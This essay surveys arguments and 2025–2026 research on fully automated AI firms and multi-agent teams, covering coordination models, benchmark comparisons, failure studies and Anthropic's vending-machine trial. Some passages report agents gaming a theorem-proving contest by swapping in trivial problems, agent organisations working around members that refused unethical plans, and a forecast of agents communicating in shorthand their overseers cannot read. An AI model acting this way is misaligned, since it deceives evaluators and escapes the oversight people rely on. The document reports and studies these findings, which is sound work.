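In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) combined the points about shared aims and numbers to describe a company with no human workers or managers. He developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and said he was 25% sure that it roughly described how such firms would work. He assumes that AGI can do every job in a company, that its owner can copy it, and that the copies can pool what they learn. He concludes that automated firms will grow, coordinate and improve much faster than human ones. Like Dai's argument, this supports version A.

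Google can't hire a million engineers as good as its best, but it could copy an AI with their skills and judgment. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and give each copy a different project. Patel thinks management would change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. They could review every piece of code and answer every customer while following one strategy.

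In Patel's proposal, the copies would merge what they learn into a central AI, which he calls "mega-Sundar". They could send it written summaries, share their internal representations, or let it edit the insights into its network. This would address the problem that each copy knows things about its customers that the others don't. But merging may be hard. Genewein and colleagues note that an agent that studies records of another's decisions may not learn enough to make good decisions itself. Patel suggests in a footnote that limiting how much agents can send each other might be useful, because they would have to work out what matters in a message to compress it.

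**Spending more on the biggest decisions.** Filling a job would cost only as much as the computing it uses, so a company could run its ordinary workers cheaply and spend heavily on the few decisions that affect everything else. Patel thinks it would be worth Google spending $100 billion a year to run mega-Sundar, which could simulate how regulators would respond to a takeover or compare a thousand strategies. The spending would pay off only if the better decisions earned more than $100 billion a year, and the simulations would be only as good as the AI's model of regulators and rivals.

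Developers distil a large model by training a smaller one to reproduce some of its abilities. An automated firm could make specialists this way, such as an operator with detailed knowledge of every part in a data centre. Patel expects specialists to differ in skills but share most facts, because facts take up little storage. He compares them to the body's cells, which each carry the whole genome but use only part of it.

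**Evolution.** Patel accepts Branwen's explanation that good companies don't take over the world because they can't copy themselves. An automated firm could, so its owner could start a hundred versions in different industries and copy the most successful. Patel expects the gap between automated and human firms to resemble the gap between complex cells and bacteria. He writes that bacteria have barely changed in three billion years. A footnote says the biologist Niko McCarty has corrected him, but Patel keeps the general point that the merger which produced complex cells changed how complexity evolved.

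Patel's comparison with cells doesn't fit his argument well. Bacteria already copy themselves quickly and accurately, so a lack of copying can't be what kept them simple. Complex cells came from a merger of different kinds of cell, whereas Patel's firms grow by copying one successful type. He also attributes bacteria's simplicity partly to the burden of producing energy at the cell surface, which is close to Nick Lane's account, disputed by Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov. The economic argument depends on whether owners can copy what makes a company good, so it doesn't need the comparison.

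### The computing bill and the owners' problem

One reader objected that Patel's firms would soon run short of computing power. The reader estimated that all the AI clusters in the United States could support the equivalent of a few tens of millions of workers, so companies would have to decide whether several agents were worth more than one.

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours at $10 an hour. If ten agents share the job and each spends a fifth of its time on messages to the others, they need 125 agent-hours, so the job costs $1,250 instead of $1,000 but finishes in 12.5 hours instead of 100. With a fixed budget of $1,000, the team would have to stop with a fifth of the work undone. The reader expected most companies to care more about cost than speed, because even a single agent is fast and works all night.

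This is a good objection for work that can wait. A team may still be worth the extra cost when speed matters, as during a cyberattack, or when the job is too big for one agent's working memory. The objection also doesn't help companies that employ people, since a firm that gives each job to one agent is still automated. It mainly weakens the idea that a collective wins through numbers.

Another reader asked how new and better models would appear if every company copied the current best one. A thousand copies of an excellent executive may all overlook the same market. Owners could make the copies different, but they would lose some of the unity that Patel counts as an advantage. Others asked who would buy the products once companies stopped paying wages. That is a serious question for the whole economy, but a single firm would still lose customers to a cheaper automated rival.

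Patel argues that copying would remove the principal-agent problem inside the company, because the workers would share the chief executive's aims. But he adds in a footnote that the problem between the company and its shareholders would get worse, because the AI managers would know everything while the shareholders would still know "roughly nothing".

Today a finance officer who discovers that the chief executive is misleading the owners can tell them, partly because she has a conscience and a reputation of her own. If the finance officer is a copy of the chief executive, it may see nothing wrong. The owners also can't easily replace one bad manager when all the managers are copies of the same model. Dai avoided this problem by assuming that the AI faithfully serves one person. Large companies often have many thousands of shareholders who disagree, so even a perfectly obedient AI would need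 to know which of them to obey.

### Whether one firm would absorb the economy

If a company can make an AI copy for any task, it has less reason to pay another company's profit margin. Patel therefore asks whether the first fully automated firm would take over everything. He expects firms to become much larger but doesn't think a single dominant firm is inevitable. Like Branwen, he thinks that internal plans need an outside check from profit and loss, and that a company that grows too big may stop noticing its mistakes. Firms would also still own different data. General Motors could run AI engineers as good as Tesla's but would lack the millions of hours of driving data that Tesla used to train its self-driving software.

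Economists have reached opposite conclusions about whether AI agents would make firms larger or smaller. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes how AI could make it cheaper for one company to maintain many different abilities, while the same abilities become valuable in different markets. The economy could then change suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that large firms will break up. If agents follow a shared protocol, a buyer can give each task to a specialist agent on the market, and the cost of checking the work grows only with the number of tasks. This argument is closer to version B than the others are, although companies could still own the agents. Nobody has yet tested its prediction against long-run data on firm size.

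The two papers disagree about which of Coase's costs AI will lower more, that of managing or that of dealing on the market. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, go further and calculate when the limit on firm size would disappear. They separate competence, which is how well workers do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they build on each other's work. In their example, a firm with *m* workers has

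output per worker = *L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1),

where *L* is competence and *c* is coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. When *c* is below 1, the last term is a loss that keeps growing. Output per worker is highest when *m* = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1, which gives these sizes:

| Coordination (*c*) | Best number of workers |
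|---|---|
| 0.75 (most people in the example) | 6 |
| 0.9 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

More competent workers produce more, but they don't change a firm's best size. Only better coordination makes a larger firm more efficient. In the example, two coordinators are weak at both coding and writing and have the lowest competence of anyone, yet hiring one raises a firm's best size from six to seven. At a *c* of 1 or more, output per worker keeps rising with size, so the largest firm keeps its advantage until it runs out of customers.

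Copies might reach that point because they share one aim and can hand over their entire working state, whereas people have to summarise theirs. Imas and colleagues leave open whether copies will do so. They say current models still coordinate fairly poorly, and think this helps explain why AI has so far had little effect on employment and market structure.

Their model also shows how a team of people could beat an AI that is better than any one of them. In the example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is pulled towards the lower one, so each person's competence is only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each task, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 on both tasks would beat every individual but lose to the mixed team if its copies coordinated as well as the team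 did. Adding more copies wouldn't help, because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses. A company could avoid this by running several different models, but it would then lose some of the advantages of identical copies.

Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is "a little 'ad hoc'" and say their scenarios aren't forecasts. The example also gives a group of workers the same coordination score at any size. A thousand agents might coordinate well and a million badly, in which case the limit would move but not disappear. The model supports version A only if copies cross the threshold, which Dai and Patel both more or less assumed.

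### A forecast with dates

A forecast from April 2025 predicted when agent collectives would overtake people. In its "AI corporation", dozens to hundreds of agents work in a familiar hierarchy, and people write their instructions and fix their mistakes. Its "AI superorganism" may have millions of agents that reorganise themselves with little or no human oversight. These agents work out how to reach a goal that people choose. Biologists use "superorganism" more strictly, for groups with almost no internal conflict.

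The forecast's main premise was that simple agents can achieve a lot in the right arrangement, as ants do. It predicted that people would try very many arrangements, that almost all would fail, and that people would copy the first one to beat a supervised company. It concluded that such groups would take the leading role in directing humanity's future before any single agent could outperform humans. The AI corporation belongs to version A and the superorganism to version B. The last phase is close to version C, but it describes an ecosystem of AIs rather than one mind.

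| Phase | Dates | Prediction | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | April to July 2025 | People organise agents as managers and staff, with useful results | Partly right, but the biggest results came in 2026 |
| Algae | August 2025 to early 2026 | Self-organising swarms gradually overtake supervised groups | Wrong |
| Sharks | Early 2026 to early 2027 | Swarms with different owners cooperate, specialise and attack rivals | Mostly wrong so far |
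| Humans | From early 2027 | The combined intelligence of AI exceeds that of humanity | Not yet due |

The forecast's first phase described the right kind of system. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. Anthropic's prototype operating system, which it says more than 1,000 subagents built, is a clearer example of agents working as a group. Both came long after July 2025 and followed large improvements in individual models, which the forecast had said wouldn't be necessary.

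Contrary to the forecast, self-organising swarms had not overtaken supervised groups by early 2026. Even in October 2026, only about a tenth of OpenAI's researchers ran 16 or more agents at once, and people still set the research priorities. The forecast had also expected Anthropic to be among the cautious companies keeping to small, closely supervised structures, but by late 2026 Anthropic was advertising how many agents its model could coordinate.

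The third phase, which still has a few months left, has had one partial success. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But one developer was running all the agents, so this wasn't a contest between swarms with different owners.

Readers had made several of these criticisms at the time. One thought the schedule too fast, noting that *AI 2027*, another scenario, placed similar events in 2027, after agents had learned to work alone on tasks that would take a person months. The same reader called the test for the last phase useless because nobody can measure whether the "collective effective intelligence" of all AI exceeds humanity's. The reader also thought groups might be easier to control than single agents, since people can design a group's structure and read its messages. In the forecast, however, agents develop shorthand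 that people can't follow, which would remove part of that advantage.

Its author conceded that a working superorganism might never appear. Trial and error also costs money, and somebody has to recognise the rare arrangement that works. If a thousand designs each need a month of computing, and the results take a year to show up in sales, the search would take much longer than the schedule allowed.

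### Groups as a route to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues discuss groups of agents as one of four routes from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), alongside more computing and data, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves itself. By their standard, an ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. They compare such a group of experts to a large corporation or a whole research field. A collective that met this standard would therefore outperform many corporations by definition, so the argument depends on whether a group of agents could meet it.

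Genewein and colleagues' first premise is that human organisations can solve problems that no member could solve alone. They add that AGI agents could communicate faster than people, exchange exact copies of their memories and multiply within hours. They conclude that a group might become superintelligent even if no member were much cleverer than a person. The group could be centralised, with an AI chief executive who talks to every worker directly, which would suit version A. Or agents could trade with one another through prices and auctions, as in version B. They also suggest that an automated corporation might have beliefs and goals different from its members', which would be a step towards version C. They present all of these as possibilities.

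A group could also speed up its own growth. If specialised agents do the same work with less computing, the owner can use the computing this frees to run more agents, which can then specialise further. Genewein and colleagues say that today's groups often gain from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation, because their members are usually one general model with different instructions. They don't know whether copies of one model can gain much from specialising.

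They name seven possible bottlenecks, and consider it an open question how serious each will be:

- **Data:** developers may run out of good material for training, although AI could generate some of it.
- **Money and resources:** the need for chips, energy and investment may grow faster than anyone can supply them.
- **Current methods:** large neural networks may be unable to reach AGI, even with better training and tools.
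- **Harder research:** new discoveries tend to take more effort as a field matures. Keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. With tenfold growth a year, AI could supply 18 times as many artificial researchers in little more than a year, but experiments would still take time.
- **Human concepts:** AI that learns mainly from human writing may struggle to form new ideas of its own.
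- **Evaluation:** developers may be unable to tell whether systems that exceed human ability are really improving.
- **Deliberate slowdown:** accidents, public opposition or regulation may hold development back.

The limits of human concepts are especially important for the argument about groups. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model trained only on science from before Newton could work its way to general relativity. They suggest that groups might go beyond human ability even if human concepts limited each member. That seems likely for work that can be divided into parts, but less likely for discoveries that depend on a new concept, because if one copy lacked the concept, the others would too.

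The evaluation problem can get worse in a group, because one agent's trick can spread to the rest. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and others, in which agents tried to prove increasingly difficult theorems at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied it. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The objectors could not punish the cheats, and the researchers think the power to do so could have contained the cheating.

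## 2025 and 2026: what tests of agent teams found

The arguments for giant AI firms assume that more agents produce more output and that copies with one aim can coordinate with little overhead. Researchers have tested both assumptions by giving the same tasks to one agent and to a team and comparing how often each succeeds. A fair test also has to give both the same amount of computing, because a team that uses four times as much may win for that reason alone. Researchers usually measure computing in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that developers charge for.

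### How work passes through a team

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a company can repay a loan. A single agent would read the accounts, the news and the court records in turn, then write a recommendation. It keeps everything it has read in one working memory, but it does one thing at a time and the memory can fill up.

In the simplest team, the agents never communicate. Ten agents each answer the whole question alone, and a program picks the most common answer. This takes no longer than asking one agent, and the vote removes occasional slips. The vote doesn't help when most of the agents make the same mistake, and no agent can use what another has found.

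A lead agent can instead divide the question among helpers. One reads the accounts, another the news and a third the court records, and the lead agent combines their reports. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that works this way. The lead agent saves a plan, starts several helpers at once, reads what they send back and decides whether to start more. Another agent then adds the citations. The helpers' reports are much shorter than the material they read, so the team can cover more than would fit in one agent's memory. But the lead agent never sees what the helpers leave out. In the 2025 version it also had to wait for the slowest helper in each batch, and it couldn't redirect one that had misunderstood its task.

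In a team of peers, no agent leads. Each agent drafts an answer, reads the others' drafts and revises its own, often over several rounds. Peers can catch one another's errors, but the number of messages grows much faster than the number of agents. Teams that use a shared noticeboard need fewer messages. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) uses one such design for comparison, in which agents write to a common record that all of them read, without addressing anyone in particular.

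In a market, agents bid for each step of the job and the highest bidder does it. No manager assigns the work, so each step goes to an agent that can do it well only if such an agent bids the most.

### Which tasks gain from a team

In the broadest controlled comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. They gave single agents and teams the same instructions and tools, and let a single agent take more steps to make up for having no helpers. They tried four team designs: separate agents, a lead agent with helpers, peers, and a hybrid in which a lead agent's helpers also talked to one another. A program joined the separate agents' answers together without a vote, so this design had no way to correct errors.

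The average success rates for three of the designs were:

| Task | One agent | Lead agent with helpers | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Computer administration | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Agents working as peers did slightly better than a single agent at web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). Across all the tasks and team designs, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%, but the results included an 81% gain and a 70% loss.

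Financial analysis gained most from agent teams because the work splits easily. One agent can study news and regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and none has to wait for the others' results. Crafting a wall in *Minecraft*, by contrast, takes one agent three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the object. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although any agent could see both immediately. It then spent much of its limited budget on messages about a job one agent could have done alone.

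Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less left to gain and coordinating took just as much effort. This result held up best when Kim and colleagues reanalysed their data more cautiously. One exception was office tasks, where teams of peers gained a little even though a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. If this pattern holds generally, better models will make teams unnecessary for many of today's tasks, and teams will mainly help with harder ones.

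It is less clear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues say they matched total tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But the teams took between 58% and 515% more turns than a single agent, and in places the paper describes this overhead as extra tokens. If the teams did use more tokens, a strictly equal comparison would be worse for them. The results for software bugs and computer administration are also imprecise, because each combination of model and design attempted only 20 tasks.

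Kim and colleagues report that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents working under a lead agent. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, but are easy to misread as failure rates. The rate of failed tasks rose much less, to roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

### Paying for the extra successes

Teams did much better in Anthropic's internal research test, where a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. When asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team split the task among its agents and found them, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

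The team used more tokens than the single agent, though. In Anthropic's usage data, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as one agent. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use explained 80% of the differences in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on a problem. This helps when one agent's memory is too small to use the extra tokens well, but it means that much of the teams' advantage came from using more tokens.

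Whether a team of agents is worth buying depends on the job. Suppose a single agent succeeds 50% of the time at $1 per attempt, and a team succeeds 70% of the time at $4. On 100 jobs, the single agent costs $100 and completes 50, while the team costs $400 and completes 70. The team's 20 extra successes cost $300, or $15 each. That price makes sense for a bank that would lose thousands from a bad loan, but not for a shop that wants product descriptions worth $5 each.

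The owner could also run the single agent a second time on each job it fails. If the second attempt has the same 50% chance of success, the agent completes 75 of the 100 jobs for $150, which beats the team on both jobs completed and cost. This works only if the owner can tell when the first attempt failed, and if the agent doesn't fail at the same jobs every time.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with five team designs, giving each the same budget of reasoning tokens. The designs included a sequence of agents, a debate, and several agents whose answers went to a judge. Each question required linking several facts, for example to find the birthplace of a company's founder. At every budget except the smallest, the single agent was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. With 500 tokens,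 it averaged 39% across the models and two question sets, compared with 38% for the best team design.

Tran and Kiela also offer a mathematical reason. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its memory, and *M* the messages that a team makes from *C*. Because the messages contain only what someone took from *C*, they can't carry more information about the answer:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

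where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. An ideal agent with the full notes can always do at least as well as one that reads a summary.

Unlike ideal readers, real agents overlook facts in long or cluttered material, so a helper that extracts the relevant page may be more useful than the whole file. The inequality also assumes that the team starts with the same information as the single agent, so it doesn't apply to helpers that search different websites and bring back facts that a single agent would never have found with the same budget. Tran and Kiela's result is therefore strongest for compact reasoning problems and applies less to the broad searches in Anthropic's test.

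At the smallest budget, 100 tokens, debating agents averaged 37% and a single agent averaged 29%. Tran and Kiela discount this result because neither had room for useful reasoning. They also found that a Google Gemini model working alone showed far less reasoning than its budget allowed, and that calling the model several times produced more. A team can therefore use more computing than a single agent even when their stated budgets match.

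### A market in place of a manager

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), an experiment by researchers at Harvard, MIT and elsewhere, comes closest to Hayek's idea of coordination through prices. Every agent used the same language model but had different instructions about when to act and what to do. At each step, the agents decided whether they were suited to it, and the highest bidder acted and paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it. Any reward from the task went to the agent whose action earned it.

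For example, suppose a planner bids 3, a solver bids 5 and a checker bids 6, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays the system 3 and receives 5 from the solver, so it makes 2. The solver pays 5 and receives 6, so it makes 1. The checker pays 6 and receives 10, so it makes 4. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 6. A checker that keeps receiving bad work eventually goes bankrupt, and the planner and solver lose the buyer that made their work profitable.

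Agents also pay rent, so those that do nothing run out of money. The system replaces bankrupt agents with modified versions and makes varied copies of rich ones. It sets each new agent's bid slightly above its competitors' so that the agent gets at least one chance to act, and then never changes the bid. These fixed bids are much cruder than the prices Hayek described, which rise and fall as conditions change.

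On a set of mathematics problems, a market of agents built on the small model Llama 3.1 averaged 43.9% across runs, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent that could attempt the whole problem. In its best run, the market improved from 15.9% to 57.0%. It did better than a single agent on financial research, averaging 52.5% against 45.0%, and its chip designs scored 9% better than a single agent's on a combined measure of energy use and delay.

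Qi and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On financial research, the average dropped from 52.5% to 48.0% without auctions, to 33.5% without copying successful agents, and to 26.0% without replacing failed ones. So most of the improvement came from replacing failed agents and copying successful ones. This fits Branwen's suggestion that companies improve slowly because they can't copy what works.

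The comparison doesn't settle which approach is better for the same money. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), Harvard's account of the project, says that the groups had only 10 to 17 agents and that the researchers still plan to compare teams with single models at equal computing budgets. It also repeats the 57% figure without the lower average. One owner ran the market, set its rules and paid the rewards, so the market was a way of organising work within version A of the claim, not an economy without companies.

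Other tests of agent markets had mixed results. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) found that auctions assigned work more accurately than a model acting as dispatcher, at a similar cost. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic trading experiments with language models in place of people. Prices approached the efficient level more slowly than they do among people, or not at all. A market designed and tuned for agents may therefore work well, but agents may trade badly in one built for people.

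### Where teams go wrong

In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues published the best-known study of why agent teams fail, which sorted failures from recorded runs into 14 types. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about 42% were specification problems, such as vague instructions or badly defined roles. Another 37% arose between agents, for instance when one ignored what another had told it, and 21% came from poor checking of the finished work.

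Anthropic's early teams had all three kinds of trouble. They started 50 helpers for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and distracted one another with updates. When a lead agent told its helpers only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others duplicated each other's search on current supply chains. Anthropic reduced these problems by having lead agents give each helper a goal, an output format and clear limits. It also told lead agents how much effort to use, from one agent for a simple fact to more than ten for complex research.

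According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the failure study also tried clearer roles and different ways of directing the agents, but found that these weren't enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports the study's conclusion that better models won't solve everything either, because even a group of capable people can fail if it is badly organised. That conclusion was based on much weaker models than today's, so later results could overturn it.

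Small losses add up when work passes through many agents. Suppose each handoff preserves everything the next agent needs 98% of the time. If the losses are independent and nobody corrects them, the probability that twenty handoffs all succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A check that catches half the errors at each step raises this to 82%. This resembles control loss in a human hierarchy, and the remedies are similar.

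Kim and colleagues found that teams in which a lead agent or peers reviewed the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while agents working separately made slightly more. But failures such as misread messages and clashes over who should do what became more common as communication grew more elaborate. They affected 1.8% of cases with a lead agent, 3.2% with peers and 12.4% in the hybrid design.

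Agreement among agents can also hide a mistake. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams that estimated the probabilities of events. In one case, peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents late in a sequence gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies further failures in networks of agents with different owners. Cemri's list doesn't contain them because the systems it covers shared a workspace and a coordinator. For example, an agent may never find out that another has the ability it needs, or may find the right partner only if it happens to word its request in a certain way. A company can give all its agents one directory and shared files, but a network without a company, as in version B,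 would have to build these or pay someone to provide them.

### Why copies share their mistakes

Copies of one model should understand each other more easily than different models would, because they learned the same words, file formats and ways of dividing a problem. They can read each other's working notes, and a short note from one is likely to mean the same thing to another. But they also learned the same misconceptions. If one copy misreads a misleading clause in a contract, a second copy checking its work may misread it the same way.

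A simple formula shows how much this limits the value of numbers. Suppose *n* copies each estimate next year's sales, and their errors have the same variance *v* and a correlation of *q* between any two copies. The variance of the average error contains *n* terms of *v* and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *qv*, all divided by *n*²:

[*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*qv*]/*n*² = *v* × (*q* + (1 − *q*)/*n*).

For example, if *q* = 0.5, ten copies reduce the variance to 55% of a single copy's, and a thousand reduce it to 50.05%. A thousand copies are therefore only slightly better than ten, and about as good as two forecasters whose errors are unrelated.

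The actual correlation may be higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At 0.77, adding forecasters can reduce the variance by at most 23%, whereas at 0.2 the limit is 80%. The three models came from different companies, so errors would probably be even more correlated among copies of one model.

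Voting has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of them, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Mixing models from different developers has limited benefits, which may shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, as did models from the same developer. In a small test on web research by Kim and colleagues, mixed teams under a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams of peers gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

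Shared mistakes matter most when agents make judgments, such as which product to launch or whether a report is correct. They matter less when the agents do different jobs and something outside the group checks the results. For example, a thousand copies of an agent can usefully test a thousand versions of a program, because running each version shows whether it works.

### When the group behaves worse than its members

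The economic argument also assumes that a group of loyal agents will be loyal as a group. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested something close to this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They compared single agents with simulated organisations running the same model on 12 tasks. Ten asked a consultancy for a business plan in situations based on real cases where American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. For the other two, a software team had to build a news recommender, which could get more views by promoting misinformation, and a hospital system, which could save money by leaving patients with sepsis untreated.

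On average, the organisations scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. Another model judged the ethics of the plans using principles from the document Anthropic publishes on how Claude should behave. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than organisations on a seven-point scale. Some of this gap came from single agents refusing the task, which earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. People who rated 74 of the plans without knowing which system wrote them also found a gap.

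Shen and colleagues give two explanations. Agents that worked on a narrow part of the problem, such as costs, lost sight of ethical limits on the whole plan. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, so the refusals rarely affected the final plan. Simple review by other agents didn't close the gap.

This finding counts against the idea that copying a trustworthy agent produces a trustworthy company. Every member ran the same model, but the organisation made different choices from a single agent. The finding also matters for the checks that employees now provide, because one copy's refusal is of little use if the others can work around it.

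The business results are weaker evidence that such organisations would beat real companies. A model graded the consultancy's plans using a rubric for student-style case competitions, with criteria such as innovation and cost savings, and no client tried the plans. The researchers also designed the tasks so that business goals and ethics conflicted, and they don't claim that every model or organisation has the same gap.

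Other researchers see teams as a way to make AI safer. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose teams of specialists with limited abilities and permissions. No member would have enough access to do serious harm, and people could trace a failure to its source. They concede that such a team would be less generally capable for the same amount of computing. Shen's results suggest that dividing up the work isn't enough to make it safe, and that somebody must remain responsible for limits that apply to the whole job.

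### From nine agents to thousands

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance was best at seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams under a lead agent gained little beyond five. They also fitted a formula for the total number of turns that *n* agents take:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

The curve gives 157 turns for ten agents, or about 16 each, compared with 7 for a single agent working alone. It would give about 400,000 for a thousand agents, or 400 each, but a curve based on such small teams is not a reliable guide to one that large.

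On app-building tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, although total tokens kept rising as the team grew. These token counts don't show whether the larger teams built better apps.

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of up to 100 agents. They gave each agent one piece of a dataset and asked the team for an answer that depended on all the pieces. The easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, only required collecting results. The hardest, such as sorting the whole list, could require information from every agent to reach every other agent. The best of three open models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 62% on the easiest tasks and 12% on the hardest. Success on the hardest tasks fell to zero with 50 or more agents, but stayed above 40% on the easiest tasks even with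 100 agents.

The agents usually exchanged plenty of information but failed to combine it correctly. Sharing files, the method most like an ant's scent trail, generally worked worse than sending messages, even though a similar amount of information got through. All the agents in a team ran the same model and had the same goal, so conflicting aims can't explain the failures. That counts against Wei Dai's premise that conflicting aims cause almost all coordination costs.

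The test was hard in an unusual way because every agent had to produce the complete answer. Most employees don't need to know everything their company knows, and an ordinary program can sort a list without any agents. The models were also from 2025, but newer models had similar trouble in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026). In that test, agents in a simulated world had to gather resources, develop technology and meet to build things together. Teams earned only about 6% of the possible score, and larger models weren't consistently better.

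*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) describes groups of 8 to 512 agents that shared one model. The researchers gave larger groups more work. That suits a study of how agents organise themselves, but it doesn't show whether extra agents would do a fixed job better or more cheaply. Anthropic's prototype operating system, built with more than 1,000 subagents, shows that a group of that size can finish a large project. Anthropic's account doesn't compare that group with ten agents on the same budget.

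None of these tests therefore shows whether thousands of agents would do better than a few at equal cost. A large group might avoid the limits on small teams by working as hundreds of separate teams, each with a clear task and few links to the others. It might also keep records and improve its methods over months, whereas agents in most of these tests did one short task at a time. But information could get lost in more places with more teams, and an early mistake could spread further over months before anyone noticed.

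## 2025 and 2026: agents in business, and what a firm has that a network lacks

A business has to operate for months, pay its bills and sell to people who can refuse to buy, unlike an agent team in a short test. Since 2025, Anthropic and the San Francisco startup Andon Labs have put agents in charge of vending machines, a gift shop and a café, and released enough detail for outsiders to judge the results.

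### A vending machine in the lunchroom

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, in which a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for paying. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

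The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Its worst loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they were nearly all of its customers, and it was offering discount codes again within days of announcing an end to them. It also claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

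Anthropic then gave Claudius newer models and better tools. It could now see what each item had cost, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared and that the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. People wrote that procedure after watching Claudius fail, much as a company writes a checklist after an expensive mistake.

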